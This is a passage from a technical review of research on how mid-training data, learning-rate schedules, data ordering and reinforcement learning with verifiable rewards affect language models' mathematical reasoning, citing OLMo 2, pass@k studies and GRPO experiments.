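| 13 billion | 5 trillion | 37.3% | 75.1% |
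| 32 billion | 7 trillion | 56.2% | 78.8% |

The mid-training runs used 50 billion tokens for the two smaller models and 100 or 300 billion for the two larger ones. For all but the smallest model, Ai2 averaged the weights of several runs. After mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than the 32-billion-parameter model had before mid-training, with about a seventh of the compute.

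Other open models show gains of varying size. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 100-billion-token stage, again with synthetic mathematics, and a new method for removing test questions from the data. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports a rise from 6.7% to 23.5% on GSM8K and attributes the low final score to a lack of mathematical data. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model pretrained on only 210 billion tokens rose from 35.3% to 83.3% after another 100 billion. This comparison overstates the gain because the earlier test used a plain format with five solved examples, while the later one used a chat format with none, which suited a model that had just trained on instructions and replies.

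*PRISM* (2026) varied the data in the stage for Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on several mathematics tests rose from 9.0% to 36.4% with mathematics data alone, to 45.0% with code added, and to 48.8% with both code and science added.

Much of this comes from practice on problems like those in the test. OLMo 2's mix included GSM8K's training problems, copies of them with the numbers changed, and several billion tokens rewritten from the TinyGSM problems. But the improvement remained when the ZGCM-1 team fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same data before testing it, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had done. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 35.8% to 74.1% over mid-training. The last checkpoint had three passes of fine-tuning and the earlier ones had two, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gain of 38 points.

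### Timing or added data?

Mid-training usually combines new data with a falling learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The OLMo 2 team separated the two. They took a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint and trained it on 50 billion more tokens of various mixes, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. They scored the results on 200 GSM8K problems:

| Mix for the last 50 billion tokens | GSM8K accuracy |
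|---|---|
| None (the checkpoint itself) | 28.5% |
| Same mix as in pretraining | 27.0% |
| Better web and reference text, plus GSM8K's training problems | 28.5% |
| Better web text with instruction data | 46.0% |
| Better web text with mathematics | 52.0% |
| Better web text with both | 46.5% |

Lowering the learning rate did nothing for mathematics on its own, although it improved scores on other benchmarks. Cleaner web text didn't help either, even with GSM8K's training problems included, though these made up only 0.003% of the mix. Accuracy rose only when the mix included instructions or a substantial amount of mathematics. (The last three scores are too close to rank with 200 problems.)

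A small amount of mathematics was enough. In smaller trials, adding about 200 million tokens of mathematics to web text raised accuracy from 28.5% to between 61% and 64%. Those mathematics tokens equaled a twenty-thousandth of the model's earlier training data. Doubling or quadrupling them added at most another 2.5 points.

This shows that the data cause the gain, but not whether the same data would have worked as well earlier. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests the effect of timing with four schedules that have the same average share of mid-training data. The share stayed constant, rose from zero, fell to zero at the end, or fell to zero by the halfway point. Final accuracy on mathematics was between 24.0% and 24.8% for all four. Even the model that saw no such data in the second half of training kept its gains.

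Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, found that later was slightly worse. They trained a 150-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps, with worked solutions making up 20% of all tokens and mathematical web text the rest. They then delayed the solutions and packed them into the remaining steps:

| Steps before the solutions start | Share of solutions afterwards | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
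|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

Waiting until 40% of the way through training to add the solutions lowered the typical probability of a correct token, exp(−loss), only slightly, from 17.5% to 17.0%. Waiting until 80% lowered it to 9.0%. However, a longer delay also made the solutions a larger share of the remaining training data, which can do harm by itself. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on only these solutions, repeating them up to 36 times, and its loss on GSM8K rose to 7.5 as it overfitted. The larger share therefore probably caused some of the drop in the bottom row. The study also measured loss instead of accuracy, since a model this small solves few problems.

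At the scales tested so far, nearly all of the mid-training gain seems to come from the added data. Neither study supports the idea that mathematics has a special effect when models train on it last.

### Why developers still put it late

Developers add mathematical text late in training partly for convenience. Good mathematical text is scarce, and they want to try many mixes before committing to one. The OLMo 2 team ran 19 small trials from existing checkpoints, using 130 billion tokens in total. Testing each mix from the beginning of pretraining would have taken trillions of tokens per trial.

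The other reason is that models tend to forget, which a model with one parameter can illustrate. Suppose that each example moves the parameter w a fraction a of the way towards a value x that suits that example:

w_new = (1 − a) × w + a × x,

where a is proportional to the learning rate. After T steps, the example from step t contributes to the final value with weight

a_t × (1 − a_(t+1)) × (1 − a_(t+2)) × … × (1 − a_T).

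If the learning rate a stays at 0.01, the last example has a weight of 1%, one from 100 steps earlier has 0.37%, and one from 500 steps earlier has less than 0.01%, so the best data should come last. But a constant rate also makes w fluctuate with every new example, so developers lower the rate to average out this noise. If a falls steadily to zero over the last 1,000 steps, the final examples have almost no weight, and the most influential ones come about 300 steps before the end.

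A similar trade-off appears in real models with billions of parameters. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports 19 sweeps over combinations of the two schedules. The best combinations introduced the mid-training data first and lowered the learning rate afterwards. In two set-ups with an ordinary dense model, the best decay covered the last 40% of mid-training in one and the last 20% in the other. Keeping the rate constant, or lowering it from the moment the new data arrived, left a higher loss on that data. This is consistent with the paper's theory for a simple noisy model, in which putting all the new data at the end is optimal under a constant rate but may not be under a steep decay. With long enough training and some further assumptions, the best schedule in this theory starts with ordinary text, moves through a mixture and ends with the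 new data alone.

The same data, added late in training, can help under one learning-rate schedule and hurt under another. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that raised the share of curated data over the last 10% of training. Under a schedule that kept the learning rate constant until that point and then lowered it, the extra curated data improved the average benchmark score. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, the score fell slightly. The report suggests that the model needs time to adapt to new data, and that the cosine schedule's updates were too small by then. The result needs repeating on mathematics, because the drop was slight and the score was an average over general benchmarks.

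*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to find the best position for good data in a training run. It measures the final model's loss on each training batch, which shows how well the model retained data from that point in the run. In tests with 610-million-parameter models, the best position wasn't always the end. One learning-rate schedule cut the rate to 1% of its peak 70% of the way through training, so later data could change the model only slightly.

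The share of new data also matters. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), a mix with 80% code gave the lowest loss on code when it started early in training, but did much worse than a mix with 10% code when it started after 105 billion tokens. This matches the sharp rise in loss when Huang and colleagues put all their solutions in the last fifth of training.

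### Sorting problems in post-training

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to rate the difficulty of every problem. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (October 2025), Jia, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They used ten measures of difficulty, some describing the problem, such as the number of reasoning steps or the complexity of its notation, and others describing the model's response to it, such as how uncertain its predictions are. For each measure, they ordered the problems from easiest to hardest and from hardest to easiest, and compared the results with random order.

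They conclude that well-chosen curricula can improve reasoning significantly, but that the best direction depends on the model and the test. Their scores can also be read more sceptically. They tested ten measures in two directions on three models, which gives 60 comparisons with random order on GSM8K. Sorting did better in 35 of them, worse in 22 and the same in 3, and the average gain was 0.8 points. Each score comes from 512 problems, so it is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

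The largest gain over random order was 8.4 points, for Llama trained on problems with the most reasoning steps first. This hard-to-easy order also helped the other two models, by 5.3 and 2.5 points. The effect may be real, but three of the 20 orderings beat random order on all three models, and two or three would be expected to do so by chance.

The study reports only one random-order score per model and test, so luck in that baseline could also explain some of the differences between models. On the MATH benchmark, 19 of the 20 orderings scored below random order for Mistral, while 18 of the 20 scored above it for Llama. Mistral's random-order run may have been lucky and Llama's unlucky, which is a simpler explanation than that almost any sorting harms one model and helps the other. Training each model on several random shuffles would show which explanation is right.

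A stricter test followed in March 2026. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, generated word problems and logic puzzles in which they controlled the number of reasoning steps. In the main set of word problems, each character's number of objects depends on the previous character's, so a problem with five steps contains a chain of five calculations. They trained models on problems with one to five steps and tested them on up to 18, with the same number of updates for every order. These are the results for problems with at least 11 steps, after reinforcement learning:

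| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training made a large difference to some of these models, but the order of the data made almost none. On a second kind of word problem, three of the models scored 1 or 2 points lower with easy-to-hard order than with random order. Results were similar for hard-to-easy and mixed orders, for supervised fine-tuning, and on the logic puzzles.

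This is good evidence against simple curricula in post-training, but weaker evidence about models that start with no ability. All four models in the table already solved at least 95% of the one-step problems before training, so they had little to learn from the easiest part of the curriculum. Mordig and colleagues also point out that a curriculum might help models learn faster without changing their final performance, a possibility they didn't test, and that schedules that adapt to a model's progress could work better.

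### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is over what "easy" means. Elgaar and Amiri chose measures that track a model's loss, so they count text as easy if a model can predict it. Their word-frequency order starts with the rarest words, because source code and tables are full of unusual strings but are highly predictable. A schoolteacher would probably start with common words. The direction of the order mattered in their experiments, at least for small models. When they reversed the order by verbs for a 31-million-parameter model, its accuracy advantage late in training disappeared.

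Sorting by any such measure also changes when the model trains on each source. In the frequency order, material from GitHub and Stack Exchange comes mostly early, medical abstracts in the middle and general web pages late. The experiment therefore tests the effect of putting code first as much as the effect of putting easy samples first. A researcher could separate the two effects by sorting the samples within each source and keeping the mix of sources constant throughout training.

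Training length may matter too. *Beyond Random Sampling*, which found an advantage for ordered data, used main runs of 10 and 20 billion tokens. In Elgaar and Amiri's experiments, the orders looked similar between 10 and 60 billion tokens, and differences between them appeared in the small models only later.

The learning rate also complicates comparisons between orders, because most schedules lower it during training. An easy-to-hard order therefore gives the hardest examples the smallest updates. If a curriculum fails under such a schedule, the order itself may be unhelpful, or the hard examples may have had too little influence. Comparing the same orders at a constant learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

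### Does order move the threshold?

Mid-training can change where a threshold appears. Before mid-training, the four OLMo 2 models scored 3%, 24%, 37% and 56% on GSM8K, from smallest to largest, which suggests that the ability emerges somewhere between 1 and 7 billion parameters. But even the smallest model scored 44% after mid-training, which made up the last 1.2% of its training tokens, so any threshold must lie below 1 billion. That model used about 3.5 × 10²² FLOPs in total, roughly a ninth as much as the largest GPT-3, which solved 47% of the problems with a chain of thought.

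The timing experiments suggest that this shift comes from the contents of the mid-training data, and that spreading the same data through the run could have produced similar final scores. Order does affect when the ability appears during the run. ZGCM-1, which was trained on mathematical text from the start, solved about 12% of a GSM8K sample after 40 to 70 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is around 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a ninth of the threshold that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for older models without extra practice. At 1 trillion tokens it solved 39%, while OLMo 2 7B, whose pretraining mix had well under 1% of specifically mathematical text, solved 24% after 4 trillion. The two models differ in many other ways, including their optimisers, so the comparison shows only that the ability can appear very early.

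Changing the training data partway through is a problem for forecasts that extend a curve from earlier checkpoints. OLMo 2 1B still scored near zero after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, and no formula fitted to those scores could have accounted for the later change in data.

It is less clear whether a better order could help models learn to reason with less training. Huang and colleagues' results hint that an early start gives slightly lower loss than a late one, but only in a very small model. Answering the question would require training several large models on the same data in different orders and counting how many tokens each needs to reach a given GSM8K score, which none of these studies did.

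## Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning ability?

In mid-training, a model learns from solutions that someone else has written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which usually comes later, needs only problems and a program that checks final answers. The model writes its own solutions, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on competition problems. After 150 steps, it solved 74.4% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt, up from 34.5%. Its parameter count and pretraining compute had not changed, so a threshold plotted against either would not show this improvement.

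Researchers disagree about what such a gain means. Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR only raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. If so, the ability comes from pretraining, and the base model's first-attempt scores understate it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL Grokking Recipe* that reinforcement learning can also find procedures the original model lacks. In that case, researchers can't identify where an ability begins from pretraining compute alone.

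### How the rewards work

Most of these studies use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, often 8 or 16. A program gives each one a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

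Suppose that two of eight solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters in the direction

sum over i of A_i × ∇ log p(solution i),

which raises the probability of the right solutions and lowers that of the wrong ones. Every token in a solution shares the same reward, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number also becomes more likely.

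If all eight solutions are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The method can reward a solution only after the model has written it, which is the main reason to doubt that it can teach something entirely new.

### What many attempts reveal

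If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should find them too, given enough attempts. Researchers therefore compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training, with k at 256 or more. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

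Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover on every mathematics benchmark they tried, including GSM8K. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | New competition problems, pass@1 | New competition problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
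| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Coverage fell later, so the loss may result more from training too long on a small set of problems than from reinforcement learning itself. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the original model rarely solves. Training can commit the model to a common wrong approach before a right one appears in the samples.

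On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 when it had many attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. By contrast, fine-tuning a related model on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised its pass@k at every k, so training on a stronger model's solutions can increase the share of problems a model can solve.

A model can succeed on pass@k by guessing the right number. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any working, and the pass@k curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. The original model had written at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the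 25 such problems it solved, so luck explains little of its success on GSM8K.

A score of zero also does not prove that a model can't solve a problem. If a model fails 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, the upper end of a 95% interval. With unlimited attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends partly on how many attempts researchers can run.

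### Grade-school problems

The studies of GSM8K mostly support Yue and colleagues. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model:

| Attempts (k) | Share of the 29 problems solved |
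|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

The original model could already solve all 29 problems, but they were not very hard for it, since it solved them almost a quarter of the time on a single random attempt. The result explains this model's gains on GSM8K well, but it can't show what happens on problems that a model almost never solves.

Some of the gain in such experiments comes from learning the required answer format rather than from better reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and scored its answers with and without a required format. With the format required, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, mainly because the share of answers in the right format rose from 9% to 53%. When they ignored the format, accuracy changed much less. They could reproduce the gain in the format-required score without further training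 by adding a few directions associated with formatting to the original model's internal activations. A further 2,000 steps of training raised the score that ignored format from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that reasoning also improved modestly.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128. They also planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, so training doesn't seem to have changed how the model represents these mistakes. However, the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and accuracy improved so little afterwards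 that there may have been little internal change to find.

Other work on model internals suggests that RLVR does build new reasoning behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. But a link near zero doesn't prove that a feature was absent, because the model may have used it rarely.

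Model size may also matter. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tests, including GSM8K, shrank considerably from 7 to 32 billion parameters. It concludes that reinforcement learning builds real ability in small models but mostly improves sampling in large ones. The gap could also have shrunk because larger models gain more from fine-tuning, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

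### Competition mathematics at a larger scale

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter base model, using 320 Nvidia H200 chips. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as discovery followed by sharpening, which would make both sides of the debate partly right.

The rise in pass@1024 is good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only narrow what a model solves, but weaker evidence that the model learned new reasoning. The training also rewarded a required format, and the limit on reply length grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during the run. A model that learns to finish its answers properly, or to write longer working, could solve more problems without learning any new mathematics. Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as unlocking dormant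 abilities, and they think reinforcement learning can't supply concepts missing from pretraining.

Pretraining scale made a large difference. The trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way reached only 71.7% after 5,200 steps.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, a reasonable estimate of its success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost certainly include a right answer. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 further, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so harm performance on other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continuing from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth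 raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues instead trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. Their method gives wrong answers a negative reward, so the model can learn even when every answer in a group is wrong. The model could probably already solve many of these problems occasionally, since a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed a larger number that the original had solved.

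Cai and colleagues got larger gains by also training on a stronger model's solutions. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned a model on solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of that model's ability, then ran reinforcement learning. Their method raised pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases where an original model failed all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. They failed in only 38 cases where the original had succeeded, so chance can explain only part of the change.

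This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can build on a new approach once the model has seen one, but doesn't show that it finds the approach by itself. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models was already a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but it solved 15.2% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Formatting or limits on reply length may have hidden some of its ability, and training may have restored it.

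### Programming puzzles out of reach

Sun and colleagues designed their experiment to make the original model fail. They invented a small programming language based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had never seen the language, made 128 attempts at each of these puzzles and solved none.

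Ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect, because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then switched back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, although it differs from the grokking of small networks on arithmetic tables, where the model has already memorised its training examples.

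The long wait makes sense given how rare the rewards were. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would earn a reward about once every 13 steps. At 1%, it would earn nearly eight per step. Each success makes further successes more likely, so learning speeds up.

A model with one adjustable number z shows how strong this effect can be. Let the success rate be p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and suppose that training changes z in proportion to its effect on p, which is p(1 − p). The success rate then changes at a speed proportional to

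[p(1 − p)]².

At p = 50%, p increases more than 600 times as fast as at p = 1%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, reduces the ratio to about 130, which is still enough to produce a long plateau followed by a steep rise.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from practically no success to reliable success. But the training needed partial credit to get started, and partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, it helped the model pass a few more test cases, but the model never solved a whole puzzle. Training first on easier families, instead of giving partial credit, worked when those puzzles involved similar pattern matching but failed when they involved comparing numbers.

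Programming suits this approach because a program can pass some tests and fail others. A word problem usually has only one number to check, the final answer, so partial credit would require someone to grade the steps.

### When better steps add up to a new ability

Both sides could be right if reinforcement learning improves steps that a model can already do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, start from the fact that the success rates of independent steps multiply, much as token probabilities do in the p^L formula. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves an eight-step problem only 6% of the time. If each step improves to 95%, it solves the problem 66% of the time. The calculation also gives the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds:

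| Accuracy per step | One attempt at eight steps | At least one success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.007% | 6.5% |
| 40% | 0.07% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 98% |
| 70% | 5.8% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 17% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 66% | nearly 100% |

As the steps improve, pass@1024 rises first and levels off, and most of the rise in pass@1 comes later. Ring-Zero showed the same pattern. Steady improvement in individual steps could also produce this pattern, without separate periods of discovery and sharpening.

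Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four invented systems of symbols. One is integer addition with numbers written in base 7, using the letters a to g for the digits 0 to 6. Moving forward by "ad" (3) and back by "ef" (33) ends 30 places behind the starting point, and the model must write that 30 as "ec". The other three systems involve knitting instructions, a Rubik's Cube, and a set of three rotors with 26 positions each.

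The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Among problems that the original models had failed 128 times, 22.6% became solvable, defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on the newly solvable problems was about 60%. Across models, the correlation between the product of the step accuracies and final accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

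Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability, but whether it is new in their own example depends heavily on the definition. A model with 30% accuracy on each of five steps solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. They expect such a model to show no success in 128 attempts, yet it would succeed at least once about 27% of the time, and about 92% of the time in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues could fairly say that the model could already produce the solution, although the ability is new for someone who needs a right answer at the first attempt.

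The steps also aren't quite as independent as the formula assumes. In the experiment by Mordig and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on long word problems from 3% to 27%. For an 11-step problem, this corresponds to an increase in accuracy per step from about 73% to 89%, yet the model could already solve at least 95% of one-step problems before training. Training seems to have most improved the model's reliability within a long solution.

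### Consequences for sharp transitions

In pretraining, exact match only affects how researchers measure a model, because the model learns from the probability it assigns to each token. In RLVR, exact match is usually the reward, so it also affects what the model learns and how fast. A model that almost never succeeds learns more slowly than one that succeeds occasionally, so the sudden rise on the *Manufactoria* puzzles can't be explained by scoring alone.

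None of these studies shows a comparable jump on ordinary arithmetic or grade-school word problems. The models tested on GSM8K could already solve most of the problems, and their scores improved without a long period at zero. The disguised addition comes closest, but Wang and colleagues report the 22.6% for all four systems together.

Reinforcement learning could also make differences between model sizes look sharper. Suppose a small base model solves a kind of problem once in a million attempts and a larger one solves it once in a hundred. Both would score close to zero on an ordinary test. With 768 attempts per step, the larger model would earn several rewards at every step, while the smaller one would need about 1,300 steps to earn its first. After the same training, one might solve nearly every problem and the other none. Anyone comparing only the trained models would see a threshold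 in size, although the base models' success rates differed by less than one percentage point. To detect this, researchers would need to sample both base models thousands of times before reinforcement learning.
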